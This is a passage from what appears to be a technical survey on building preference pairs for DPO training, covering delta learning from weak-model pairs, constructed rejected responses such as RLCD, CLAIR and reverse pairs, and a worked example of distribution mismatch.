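| SFT | 3 | – | 4.4 |
| SFT | 2 | – | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on responses with three sections lowered the number of sections in the model's responses towards three. Preference tuning on pairs where the chosen response had three sections and the rejected one had two raised the count to 81.1, although no training response had more than three. Reversing the pairs lowered the count, and pairs with equal numbers of sections barely changed it, so the difference in section count within each pair caused the change.

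Both conditions hold, but the model made nearly every word a heading, which was hardly an improvement for a reader. The DPO loss rewards movement in a direction and has no target, so nothing in the pairs showed how many sections were enough. A policy could overshoot in the same way on a shortcut feature.

For general quality, the team used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's own answers to 50,000 prompts as the chosen responses and those of a related 3-billion-parameter model as the rejected ones. The chosen responses cannot exceed the policy's ability, because the policy wrote them. DPO raised the average score from 63.9 to 64.3, while SFT on the chosen responses lowered it to 62.7 and DPO on the reversed pairs lowered it to 63.2. The 0.4-point gain is small and could be partly due to chance. The 1.1-point gap between the normal and reversed pairs is better evidence that the direction of the preference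 mattered.

### Matching Tulu 3 with small models

Geng and colleagues then tried to replace the Tulu 3 preference data. They kept the prompts and the SFT model, but had one small model write every chosen response and the next smaller model in the same family write every rejected one. Generating the data this way took about 6% of the original computation. GPT-4o rated the chosen responses from the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model at 3.98 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.44 for those in the Tulu 3 data.

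| Preference data | Chosen generator's own average on 11 benchmarks | Policy's average after training |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Tulu 3's ranked pool | Many models | 63.0 |

Training on the best small-model pairs worked as well as training on the ranked pool. The same was true for a different starting model, OLMo-2-7B-SFT, whose score rose from 50.0 to 55.0 with the Qwen pairs and to 54.8 with the ranked data its developers had built.

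The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model is about level with the Tulu SFT model only on average, however. On the MATH benchmark it scores 63.1 against 31.2, so when training raised the policy's MATH score to 42.6, the policy may simply have been learning from a model that was better at mathematics. IFEval, a test of following exact instructions, gives clearer evidence that a policy can improve by training on responses from weaker models. The policy's score rose from 71.3 to 78.6 after training on responses from the two Qwen models, which scored 64.0 and 44.2. Similarly, the Llama pairs raised the policy's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 76.0 to 81.5, although the better of the two generators scored only 75.7.

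The team read through the Qwen pairs to see how the two models' responses differed. In some pairs, the larger model was right and the smaller one was wrong. In others, the larger model gave more detail, or worked through the problem while the smaller one only stated a result. The rejected responses were longer on average, at 777 tokens against 709, probably because the smaller model sometimes repeated itself until it reached the length limit. Part of the difference was therefore repetition, a fault that a competent 8-billion-parameter policy seldom has.

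Size also doesn't predict every kind of quality, since the larger Qwen model was easier to jailbreak than the smaller one. Size-labelled pairs may not match judged data in general. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) found that size-labelled pairs from two fixed models did worse than judged data from many models.

### How large the gap should be

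Qwen 2.5 comes in seven sizes from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, which make 21 possible pairs of models. Geng and colleagues built a dataset from each pair, trained the Tulu SFT model on each dataset and compared the results with the average gap between GPT-4o's scores for the two responses. Performance rose with the gap until the gap reached about 0.55 on the five-point scale, then levelled off. The Tulu 3 data fitted the same trend, and its gap and those of the best small-model pairs were above that level, which would explain why such different datasets gave the same result.

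Once the model generating the chosen responses was about as good as the policy, using a stronger one added little. Pairs whose chosen responses came from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which is much weaker than the policy, helped less than the gap within each pair would predict. SFT improved the policy only when the generator was stronger than the policy, and the gain kept growing with the generator's strength. Even so, DPO with chosen responses from the 3-billion-parameter model did better than SFT on responses from the 72-billion-parameter model.

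This seems at odds with Pan and colleagues' finding that raising the quality of the chosen response brought large gains on AlpacaEval. The results may differ because AlpacaEval compares chat answers, while most of the 11 benchmarks test knowledge, reasoning, mathematics or code. Geng and colleagues also reported the best dataset for each chosen generator, so their comparison would leave out cases where a strong generator was paired with an unsuitable partner.

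Two of the 21 datasets made the policy worse. Both used the 72-billion-parameter model for the chosen responses and the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model for the rejected ones. During training, the policy's probabilities for both the chosen and rejected responses fell. If both responses are much better than anything the policy usually writes, this likelihood displacement may push it away from good answers. A weak rejected response makes that less likely, because making a bad answer less probable does no harm.

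### The argument from logistic regression

To explain how two weak models can improve a stronger one, Geng and colleagues analysed a much simpler problem. Each input $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution. A model is a direction $\theta$ in $d$-dimensional space, and it labels $x$ as 1 if $\langle\theta,x\rangle \ge 0$ and 0 otherwise. The true labels come from an ideal direction $\theta^*$. A model's accuracy depends only on its angle $\varphi$ to $\theta^*$ and equals $1-\varphi/\pi$.

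Two teachers, $\theta_c$ and $\theta_r$, label every input, and the first is more accurate. A student, $\theta_0$, learns to prefer the first teacher's label $y_c$ to the second's label $y_r$ by minimizing

$$-\big(\log p_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \log p_\theta(y_r \mid x)\big).$$

Where the teachers agree, the two terms cancel and the student learns nothing. Where they disagree, it moves towards the first teacher's label. Averaged over all inputs, each step points in the direction

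$$v = \frac{\theta_c}{\lVert\theta_c\rVert} - \frac{\theta_r}{\lVert\theta_r\rVert}.$$

Let $\alpha_c$, $\alpha_r$ and $\alpha_0$ be the cosines of the angles that the first teacher, the second teacher and the student, respectively, make with $\theta^*$. The component of $v$ along $\theta^*$ is $\alpha_c-\alpha_r$, which is positive whenever the first teacher is better than the second, even if both are poor.

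The rest of $v$ is at right angles to $\theta^*$ and reflects the teachers' errors. Writing $v_\perp$ for this part, and $u_\perp$ for the corresponding part of the student scaled to unit length, training initially helps if

$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0\,\langle u_\perp, v_\perp\rangle > 0.$$

The first term is the useful signal. The second is harmful when the student shares more of its errors with the better teacher than with the weaker one, because each step then strengthens those errors. In high dimensions, two random directions are almost always nearly at right angles, so the second term is usually close to zero. For a student that is 80% accurate and teachers that are 70% and 60% accurate, Geng and colleagues calculate that at least 90% of such teacher pairs will help with more than 2,000 dimensions.

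However, the improvement can be tiny. If all the errors in this example are at right angles to each other, the formulas imply that the student's accuracy peaks at about 80.2%. If training continues indefinitely, the student ends up pointing along $v$ and its accuracy falls to about 57%, below both teachers, so the proof limits the number of training steps. Errors that the two teachers share cancel out of $v$, so two similar teachers can help much more than two unrelated ones. This is another possible reason to draw both responses from one model family.

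The proof also assumes that a linear rule can classify every input correctly, that each step uses fresh data and that the loss has neither a reference model nor DPO's shrinking weights. The most doubtful assumption for language models is that the teachers' errors are random relative to the student's. Models trained on similar text often make the same mistakes, and a policy may well share more mistakes with a strong generator than with a very weak one.

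### Olmo 3

*Olmo 3* (2025) describes a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, which also developed Tulu 3. The Think models write out long reasoning before they answer. The developers trained a model with SFT on reasoning by other models, then tried more SFT on responses from Qwen3 32B, which made it worse. They then used the same Qwen3 responses as the chosen ones in preference pairs, with much weaker responses as the rejected ones.

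| Benchmark | 7B after SFT | 7B after DPO | 32B after SFT | 32B after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 57.6 | 62.7 | 66.2 | 70.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 67.8 | 75.1 | 75.8 | 81.9 |
| AlpacaEval (chat) | 43.9 | 50.6 | 69.1 | 78.6 |
| IFEval (exact instructions) | 77.9 | 75.9 | 83.9 | 80.6 |

DPO raised scores on 11 of 17 benchmarks for the smaller model and on 14 for the larger one. Both models became worse at following exact instructions, but later reinforcement learning raised this ability above its level before DPO. The scores measure the effect of the whole DPO stage and don't include a comparison with judged pairs.

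Olmo 3 is also not a pure case of delta learning. Qwen3 32B scored higher than both Olmo SFT models on most of the benchmarks, so the chosen responses were probably better than the policy's own. SFT on them still did harm, so only the second half of the first condition held. A response can evidently be better than the policy's own and still be a poor one to imitate, perhaps because the policy has already learned what it can from that kind of reasoning.

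For the Instruct models, which answer without long reasoning, the developers combined the two designs. In some pairs the preferred response came from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B, while a GPT model ranked the responses in the rest. Curci and colleagues cite this as evidence that the two kinds of labels complement each other.

### Delta learning in reasoning models

In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked whether mathematics solutions could be labelled as preferred or rejected by which model wrote them, instead of by the usual check for correct answers. They trained Nemotron-8B, a reasoning model, on 16,500 mathematics problems, using two preference datasets. The first paired correct and incorrect solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. The second paired solutions from s1-7B and s1-3B, with the s1-7B solution labelled as preferred and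 neither solution checked.

DPO on the two datasets led to similar gains, although SFT on s1-7B's solutions made the policy worse and SFT on DeepSeek-R1's improved it. The model that wrote the chosen responses, s1-7B, was far weaker than the policy, Nemotron-8B. On the AIME 2024 competition problems, s1-7B scores 18.5% and Nemotron-8B 61.0%. Geng and colleagues' threshold for the chosen response may therefore not apply to reasoning models. The DeepSeek-R1 pairs may also have been a weak baseline, since one model wrote both solutions and they may have differed little apart from the final answer.

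Next, the team kept s1-3B as the rejected generator and used stronger and stronger models for the chosen responses, up to Nemotron-49B. Mathematics scores barely changed, but scores on science questions and programming, which were not in the training data, rose steadily. A judge rated the reasoning from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including step coherence, which is how well each step follows from the one before. The gap in step coherence between chosen and rejected responses grew from 0.96 with s1-7B to 2.08 with Nemotron-49B. Lee and colleagues credit the wider gap for the improvement. But because the rejected generator stayed the same, the chosen responses got better whenever the gap widened, so either change could explain the higher scores.

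They also tested how much the correctness of the final answer matters. Nemotron-4B generated all the responses, and the team formed pairs with every combination of correct and incorrect answers. Before training, the policy averaged about 71.1% in mathematics. Training it to prefer correct solutions to incorrect ones gave the best result, 73.0%, and training it to prefer one incorrect solution to another gave the worst, 71.9%. Even training it to prefer incorrect solutions to correct ones improved its score.

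Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the signal lies in the quality of the reasoning rather than in the answer. But some of the gain may have nothing to do with which response is better. Reversing the pairs removed the benefit in Geng and colleagues' experiments but not here, even though incorrect solutions should on average contain worse reasoning, and all four results here lie within 1.1 points of each other. Training on pairs of equal quality, or with randomly assigned labels, would show how much improvement comes from DPO on mathematics problems in general.

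Pairs from the same two models differ greatly, and selecting among them can reduce the training needed. The team took pairs that prefer s1-32B's solution to s1-3B's, ranked them by the gap between the judge's scores, and trained on those with the widest gaps. Training on the top 1,000 improved accuracy by up to 2.3 points on hard mathematics problems, and training on the top 5,000 came within 0.65 points of using all 16,500. Step coherence was the most reliable quality to select by, but 87% of its top 1,000 pairs were also in the top 1,000 for having a sensible overall plan, so the two qualities are hard to tell apart. Selection also requires a judge to score every solution before any pair can be discarded, a step that source labels avoid.

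## Making a rejected response on purpose

A weak model's answer may be worse than a strong model's in several ways at once, none of which the developers chose. Developers who want to train against a particular fault can deliberately put it in the rejected response. A constructed negative, such as the tile answer that recommends vinegar, doesn't need to be ranked and can include mistakes that the policy makes too rarely to appear in sampling.

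Developers can make a rejected response by giving the generator a different instruction, having it answer a different question, or damaging a finished response. They can also improve one of the policy's own answers and use the original as the rejected response. With all of these methods, the developer controls how the two responses differ.

### Opposite instructions to one model

In *RLCD*, Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) had one model write both responses. They made two copies of a conversation that stopped just before the assistant's reply. Beside the assistant's name, they added a short note in parentheses to request a harmless reply in the first copy and a harmful one in the second. The model's reply to the first copy became the chosen response and its reply to the second became the rejected one, with no scoring.

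Yang and colleagues followed two rules in writing the positive and negative notes. The positive note should be more likely to produce the desired quality, and the two should otherwise be worded as similarly as possible, so that the replies do not differ in unrelated ways. They found that similar wording often deserved more attention than a strong contrast.

RLCD trained a reward model on the pairs and then used it to train LLaMA-7B by reinforcement learning. A baseline method sampled two replies to the unmodified conversation and had the generator rank them. A hybrid method kept the RLCD pairs but replaced their labels with the generator's own rankings. GPT-4 compared the trained models' answers on 1,000 examples per task. The table shows how often it preferred RLCD, with either a 7- or a 30-billion-parameter generator.

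| Quality judged | Against two ordinary samples, 7B (%) | Against two ordinary samples, 30B (%) | Against relabelled RLCD pairs, 7B (%) | Against relabelled RLCD pairs, 30B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 84.8 | 60.3 | 86.0 | 54.6 |
| Helpfulness on the same prompts | 71.0 | 55.3 | 75.8 | 53.2 |
| Helpfulness on requests for advice | 85.4 | 47.8 | 86.3 | 47.3 |
| Quality of story outlines | 78.5 | 35.9 | 88.8 | 36.4 |

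With the smaller generator, RLCD won easily, and the last two columns suggest that much of its advantage came from the labels. The 7-billion-parameter model could write a better and a worse reply on request, but it was poor at judging which of two replies was better. A reward model trained on its rankings of ordinary samples agreed with human labels for harmlessness only 35.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The RLCD reward model agreed 52.4% of the time, barely better than guessing.

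The larger generator was a better judge, and most of RLCD's advantage disappeared. GPT-4 preferred the outlines from the model trained on ordinary samples, but human raters disagreed and scored RLCD as equal or slightly better on every task, including outlines. Current judges are far stronger than LLaMA-30B, so labeling responses by the instruction that produced them is probably less useful now than in 2023.

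### A good answer to the wrong question

*Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024) creates a rejected response by changing the request instead of lowering the quality of the writing. A model first answers the user's request normally, which gives the chosen response. It then writes a closely related request with a different meaning and answers that one as well as it can. This second answer becomes the rejected response to the original request.

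For the mouldy tiles, the modified question might be "How do I stop mould coming back on my bathroom tiles?" A good answer would be to run the fan after every shower and wipe the tiles dry. This answer is fluent and accurate, but it doesn't help somebody whose tiles are already mouldy.

The team used such pairs to train a judge rather than a policy. They started with 20,582 requests that called for reasoning. In the first round, a Mixtral model wrote up to 15 assessments of each pair. In later rounds, the current judge, based on Llama-3-70B-Instruct, wrote them. The team kept one assessment that picked the intended response and discarded the pair if none did. They trained the judge on these assessments, then repeated the process with the improved judge.

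After five rounds, the judge's accuracy on RewardBench, a test of picking the better of two responses, had risen from 75.4% to 88.3%. Most of the improvement came on difficult comparisons and on safety. The same model reached 87.0% when trained by the same procedure on human-labelled pairs. On MT-Bench, the judge's agreement with human raters rose only from 77.8% to 78.9%.

The team also tried asking a model for a bad answer to the original request. After one round of training, a judge trained on these answers scored 80.7% on RewardBench, compared with 83.8% for one trained on answers to a modified request. This is plausibly because a model asked to write badly makes obvious mistakes, which a judge can spot without paying much attention to the request. An answer to a modified request has no such faults, so the judge has to compare it with what the user asked. The drawback of using modified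 requests is that every pair teaches relevance, so a judge or policy that needs to learn about factual errors would need a different kind of rejected response.

### Breaking one requirement

Controlled degradation starts from a list of things that a good response must do. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs*, took such lists from benchmarks in medicine, law and finance, instruction-following and creative writing. For the harder medical prompts, each list has about 12 requirements on average. One model (Gemini 3 Pro) writes and another (GPT-4.1) checks, as follows:

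1. The writer answers the prompt, and the checker tests the answer against every requirement. If any fails, the checker explains why and the writer tries again. The answer that passes everything becomes the better response.
2. The developers pick the requirements to break, between one and five of them. The writer produces a version that breaks these and keeps all the others, at about the same length as the original.
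3. The checker confirms both that the chosen requirements are broken and that the rest still hold. If the writer broke too much or too little, it gets an explanation and another attempt.

In the tile-cleaning example, the list might include ventilation, the right dilution, a waiting time and a warning about mixing bleach with other cleaners. A version that leaves out only the waiting time would keep the other three items and fill the space with something harmless.

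Human reviewers examined 100 of the resulting items and agreed with the pipeline's labels on 92%. With a sample that small, the true agreement rate could be anywhere from about 85% to 96%. So even with a strong writer, a separate checker and repeated attempts, a noticeable minority of the responses may not have exactly the intended fault.

Li and colleagues built the 28,683 items to test models. They measured the share of items on which a base model, one with no post-training, gives the better response a higher probability. This share had a correlation of 0.91 with the same models' scores on an instruction-following benchmark after instruction tuning, so the items evidently capture differences that matter for finished models. Li and colleagues did not test whether a policy would learn more from these items than from ordinary pairs.

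### Improving the policy's own answer

In the opposite procedure, the policy's own response is the rejected one, and a revision of it is the chosen one. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) call this CLAIR in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*. A stronger model revises the policy's response to make it clearer, more correct and more engaging while changing as little as possible.

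In their example, a user supplies a table of five restaurants and asks how relevant "a restaurant in Paris" is to it. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's response first gives the number of restaurants in Paris as two, then gives the correct number, three, in the next line. GPT-4-turbo's revision keeps the outline and corrects the first figure, but it also adds an irrelevant remark about the city's fame for food. The instruction to be engaging probably leads to such additions, and training will reward them along with the correction.

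The team compared four datasets built on the same 32,000 UltraFeedback prompts. The first contained CLAIR pairs, the second contained pairs of responses sampled from the policy and ranked by GPT-4-turbo, and the third used the existing UltraFeedback responses and labels. For the fourth, the stronger model wrote a new answer without seeing the policy's, and its answer always counted as better. The fourth dataset is a useful control because it uses the same kind of generators as CLAIR but no revision.

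Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained on each dataset with several objectives and tested on two versions of MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. The table shows the gain in percentage points at the best of 18 checkpoints. Overlap is the percentage of distinct tokens across the two responses that appear in both.

| Pairs | Overlap (%) | DPO, June version | Best objective, June version | DPO, August version | Best objective, August version |
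|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | 43.1 | +0.55 | +7.65 | +5.05 | +5.95 |
| Two samples from the policy | 39.1 | +4.00 | +4.65 | +5.20 | +5.35 |
| UltraFeedback responses | 18.1 | +1.10 | +2.70 | +4.30 | +4.80 |
| New answer from the stronger model over the policy's | 24.4 | −5.00 | +2.45 | −3.10 | +5.05 |

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues emphasize the gain of 7.65 points, which closed 45% of the gap to GPT-4-turbo. It depended on an objective of their own, APO-zero, which minimizes

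$$-\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y^+)\big) + \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y^-)\big),$$

where $\hat r$ is the implicit reward. DPO can reduce its loss all the way to zero just by making the rejected response less probable. With APO-zero, that takes the loss only halfway from its starting value to its minimum. The rest of the reduction requires the chosen response to become more probable than it was at the start. This suits CLAIR, because the revisions are better than what the policy writes but start with a low probability. A variant that lowers the probability of both responses made the policy worse on the same pairs.

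With plain DPO, the policy's own ranked samples did much better than CLAIR on the June version and about equally well on the August one. Their best gain on AlpacaEval was also larger, at 7.6 points compared with 5.1 for CLAIR. All the gains in the table are larger than a developer could expect, because each comes from whichever of 18 checkpoints scored best on the test itself. The evidence that CLAIR is better than on-policy sampling is therefore weak.

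The comparison with the stronger model's new answers is more convincing. In both datasets, a strong model wrote the chosen response and the policy wrote the rejected one, but DPO did far better with the revisions on both versions of the test. Probabilities moved in much the same way during training on the two datasets, the team reports, but the content of the pairs differed. A new answer differs from the policy's in wording, order, length and emphasis, and most of these differences may have nothing to do with quality.

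### Four tests of a constructed negative

These methods suggest four questions to ask about any rejected response that somebody made on purpose.

A model told to answer badly sometimes answers well, and one told to answer well sometimes fails, so the response meant to be rejected may be the better one. *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) raises this objection to RLCD and adds a step in which the model scores the two responses after writing them. The checker in controlled degradation serves the same purpose. Another option is to discard pairs on which a judge never picks the intended response, although this also removes correctly labelled pairs that are too hard for the judge. All of these checks reduce the saving that made construction attractive.

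Ideally, the rejected response differs from the chosen one only in the intended respect, because a model can learn any other difference as a shortcut. Matching the wording of the instructions, matching the length and editing an existing text all reduce accidental differences. A developer can roughly measure the result by counting shared words, but reading some pairs and listing every difference is more useful.

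If the rejected response is easy to tell apart from the chosen one, the policy can satisfy the training objective without learning much. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) makes this criticism of methods that reject whichever sample has the lowest likelihood. Li and colleagues count items with a single broken requirement as their hardest. But checkers tend to miss subtle faults, so the labels become less certain as the pairs become harder to tell apart. Yang and colleagues accepted easier pairs to get more accurate labels.

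Lowering the probability of a response that the policy never gives has little effect on the ones it does give. A developer can check whether the policy is likely to give a response by comparing its log-probability under the policy with those of the policy's own samples. For an edited copy, the total log-probability is misleading because nearly all the words are unchanged. If an answer has a log-probability of −40 and the edit inserts a word to which the policy gives a probability of one in a thousand, the total falls only to about −47, which looks ordinary. The probability of the changed word is more informative.

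For the question about the tiles, the chosen response might be "Open a window, spray on one part bleach in ten parts water, wait ten minutes, scrub and rinse". A crude corruption would put its words in random order. A subtle factual error would change "ten minutes" to "ten seconds", which gives the bleach too little time to work. To use a real mistake instead, a stronger model could revise the policy's own answer from the first example, which gives neither a dilution nor a waiting time, by adding both.

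| Rejected response | Really worse? | Only the intended difference? | Hard to tell apart? | Would the policy write it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words in random order | Yes | No, the grammar goes as well as the advice | No | No |
| "Ten seconds" for "ten minutes" | Yes, but the checker has to know about bleach | Yes | Yes | Perhaps, depending on the policy |
| The policy's answer without quantities or times | Yes, for most users | Nearly, but the revision is six words longer | Fairly | Yes, it did |

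The scrambled answer is certainly worse than the chosen one, but it makes a poor rejected response. The policy already writes grammatical sentences, so it learns nothing about mould from the pair.

How useful the factual error is depends on how likely the policy is to write "seconds" after "wait ten". If the probability is one in five, the pair corrects a real fault, but at one in a thousand there is almost nothing to correct. Training against a rare error might still be worthwhile if the error is dangerous, such as advice to add vinegar to bleach, because even one that occurs once in ten thousand answers matters if millions of people use the model.

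Revising an answer has the opposite strengths. The policy certainly makes the mistake being corrected, but the developer has to trust that the reviser improved the answer, and adding missing information nearly always makes a response longer.

### A model's own wrong solutions in mathematics

In mathematics, many rejected responses can be wrong solutions that the policy wrote itself, because a program can check the final answer. Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) studied how to use these solutions in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote new problems with solutions, modelled on the GSM8K and MATH benchmarks. The team fine-tuned DeepSeek-Math-7B and Llama-2-7B on these, then sampled solutions from the fine-tuned models.

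Training on the models' own correct solutions was about as effective as training on the stronger models' solutions to twice as many problems. Simply pairing correct and incorrect solutions and applying DPO gave no improvement over SFT. The problem is that a wrong solution may contain five good steps and one bad one, and DPO lowers the probability of all six. A correct solution may likewise contain a pointless or mistaken step that didn't affect the answer, and DPO makes that step more likely.

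Their remedy was to find the step at which a solution goes wrong. Let $Q_i$ be the probability of reaching the correct answer when the model continues from the first $i$ steps. The advantage of step $i$ is the change that it makes:

$$A_i = Q_i - Q_{i-1}.$$

Suppose that a solution's chances of success after each of its first four steps are 0.8, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The third step lowers the chance by 0.7 (an advantage of −0.7), so the solution went wrong there. The team estimated such probabilities by sampling continuations from each step, counting an attempt as successful if at least one of five continuations reached the right answer. They cut the wrong solution off after the first step with the lowest probability and used the shortened text as the rejected response. The policy wrote all of this text, and the team chose only where to cut it.

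With these pairs, DPO did as well as SFT trained on eight times as much data. The team also proved that DPO has the same optimum as a form of reinforcement learning that weights each step by its advantage, if the two responses share their opening steps and differ only in the next one. The pairs in most of their experiments only approximated this condition, because the chosen response was a complete solution with its own opening steps.

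Later work has had better results with ordinary pairing. Lanchantin and colleagues' gains in mathematics came from pairing whole correct and incorrect solutions, and Lee and colleagues also got a small gain this way with a stronger reasoning model. In both cases, one model wrote both solutions in each pair, whereas many of the correct solutions in Setlur and colleagues' pairs came from GPT-4 and Gemini. This may partly explain why ordinary pairing failed for them, but the models and problems also differed. Their explanation of why whole solutions give an imprecise signal still applies. However, their eightfold figure comes from 7-billion-parameter models of 2023 and 2024 on two benchmarks, and there is no good reason to expect it to hold for current models.

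### When the rejected response is right for another prompt

A response that is wrong for one prompt may be right for another. If the user only asks how to remove mould, the policy's short answer about the tiles is rejected in favour of the fuller one. If the user asks for an answer in fewer than twenty words, the short answer should be preferred, because it has 18 words and the fuller one has 24.

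Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bidirectional Preference Synthesis* that ordinary pairs don't show how the better response depends on the prompt. DPO compares the two responses under a particular prompt, but the same parameters produce the answers to every prompt. If short answers appear only as rejected responses, training may make them less likely even when the user wants one.

Their remedy is to use the same two responses twice. They sampled three answers to each of 2,000 prompts with checkable constraints, such as a required format or keyword, and looked for answers that met only some of the constraints. A teacher model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave the policy a hint about what was wrong, and the policy wrote a corrected version. This produced 1,443 ordinary pairs, with the correction as the chosen response.

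The teacher then looked for failed answers that were coherent, true and complete apart from the mismatch with the instructions, and wrote a new prompt that each one satisfies. It had to replace the broken constraints with ones that fit the answer, not just delete them. A separate check confirmed that the failed answer was clearly better than the correction under the new prompt. That left 282 reverse pairs, in which the original failure is the chosen response and the correction is the rejected one.

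The team trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with DPO, once on the ordinary pairs alone and once with the reverse pairs added. They then measured the implicit rewards of the responses in 146 held-out pairs, testing each pair under both of its prompts.

| Training data | Correct ranking under the original prompt (%) | Correct ranking under the new prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 99.3 | 6.8 |
| Ordinary pairs, 282 of them duplicated | 99.3 | 6.8 |
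| With 282 reverse pairs whose prompts have mechanically altered constraints | 95.9 | 32.9 |
| With the 282 reverse pairs | 100.0 | 62.3 |

The implicit reward measures change since the start of training, so the 6.8% means that training on ordinary pairs moved probability towards the corrected response almost regardless of the prompt, even when it was the worse of the two. This is good evidence for the objection, though it does not mean that the policy would nearly always give the wrong answer. The reverse pairs mostly cancelled the effect without producing a strong preference in the other direction, since the average margin under the new prompts was close to zero.

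Because the same teacher had built both the training pairs and the test, the team repeated the test with pairs written and checked by a different model, Kimi K2.6. The result was similar, with a rise from 9.3% to 61.6%. Human reviewers who saw only the new prompt and the two responses agreed with the reversed label for 99% of 200 examples.

The effect on finished answers was smaller but in the same direction. On Multi-IF, which tests instruction-following over three turns in eight languages, the model scored 77.8 before training, 76.4 after training on ordinary pairs and 79.2 with the reverse pairs. The gap between the two trained models was widest in the third turn, at 4.3 points. On another benchmark, IFBench, training on ordinary pairs raised the average answer length from 1,584 to 5,920 tokens, compared with 2,565 when the reverse pairs were included. Reverse pairs with shuffled prompts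 recovered part of the loss on Multi-IF but lowered the IFBench score, so the match between prompt and response accounts for some of the benefit. The main results come from one small model, and the 2.9-point advantage on IFEval in the main run shrank to about 1 point in a check with three training seeds.

The objection also applies to only some rejected responses. Of 2,428 answers that met at least half of their constraints, only 316 became candidates for a reverse pair, because the filters exclude factual errors, unsafe content and incomplete answers. No sensible prompt makes it right to add vinegar to bleach or to scramble the words of an answer. The objection applies most directly to rejected responses that break a rule about format, length or language, and to good answers to the wrong question. When the response answers the wrong question, the modified question is already a prompt for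 which the rejected response should win, so a developer could make the reverse pair without writing anything new.

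## Why it matters whether the model would have written the response

At the start of training, DPO gives every pair the same weight, regardless of how often the policy would write responses like those in the pair. Equally weighted pairs can still have very different effects on what users see because of distribution mismatch, the difference between the responses in the training pairs and those the policy would write.

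### One step on four answers

Suppose a policy can give only four answers to a prompt. Two are its own, a good one with probability 0.60 and a bad one with probability 0.38. The other two, one good and one bad, are foreign, meaning that another model would write them but this policy rarely does. Each has probability 0.01.

A model computes these probabilities from scores called logits. It exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum, so an answer with logit $s_y$ has the log-probability $s_y - \log \sum_{y'} e^{s_{y'}}$. The sum is the same for both responses in a pair and cancels from the difference that DPO increases:

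$$\log \pi(y^+) - \log \pi(y^-) = s_{y^+} - s_{y^-}.$$

If every answer has a logit of its own, a DPO step therefore raises the chosen logit, lowers the rejected one by the same amount and leaves the other two alone. Let that amount be 1. The old probabilities are then multiplied by $e$ for the chosen answer, by $1/e$ for the rejected one and by 1 for the rest, and all four are divided by

$$Z = 1 + 1.72\,\pi(y^+) - 0.63\,\pi(y^-)$$

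so that they sum to one again.

| Training pair | Own good | Own bad | Foreign good | Foreign bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Own good over own bad | 0.91 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Foreign good over own bad | 0.77 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Own good over foreign bad | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.005 | 0.002 |
| Foreign good over foreign bad | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.03 | 0.004 |

Training on the own pair cuts the share of bad answers from 39% to about 8%. Training on the foreign pair only cuts it to 38%, because when both responses are rare, $Z$ stays close to 1 and the probabilities of other responses barely change. Yet the probability ratio of chosen to rejected grows by the same factor, $e^2 \approx 7.4$, in every row, so the training loss falls equally and a developer watching only the loss could not tell which step was useful.

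When the chosen answer is another model's good answer and the rejected one is the policy's own bad answer, most of the probability that the bad answer loses goes to the policy's own good answer. The pair therefore works mainly by discouraging a mistake the policy makes. More steps on this pair would eventually have an effect too. After four of them, the other model's answer would have a probability of 0.36 and the policy's bad answer would be down to 0.25, but this improvement would come from the policy switching to the other model's answer.

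### What the example leaves out

A language model computes the probabilities of all responses from the same parameters, not from a separate logit for each response. A training step on one preference pair therefore also changes the probabilities of responses outside that pair.

Suppose that the four logits depend on only two learned numbers, one for quality and one for source. Training on the two foreign answers changes only the quality number, because they have the same source and differ only in quality. If this raises the foreign good answer's logit by 1 and lowers the foreign bad answer's by 1, it does the same to the policy's own good and bad answers. The probability of the policy's own bad answer then falls to 0.08, as it did after training on the policy's own pair. Geng and colleagues' results with weak generators must depend on this kind of generalisation, since the policy improved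 on benchmarks by learning from other models' answers.

Training the policy to prefer a good answer from another source over its own bad answer changes both numbers, because the two answers differ in both quality and source. The policy's own good answer then gains from being good and loses the same amount from being the policy's own.

In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) simulated DPO with and without features shared between responses. In the first simulation, 16 shared features described 100 possible responses, and DPO trained on 10,000 pairs drawn from 50 of those responses, which did not include the best one. DPO lowered the average log-probability of the preferred responses in the data but raised that of the best response. In the second simulation, 500 responses shared no features, and the pairs came from half of them. DPO still moved probability to the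 other half, although those responses had random rewards and nothing in the data favoured them.

A language model lies somewhere between these extremes. How well training on a foreign pair generalises depends on whether the model represents the difference between two foreign answers the same way it represents the difference between two of its own, which no formula can predict.

### Coverage

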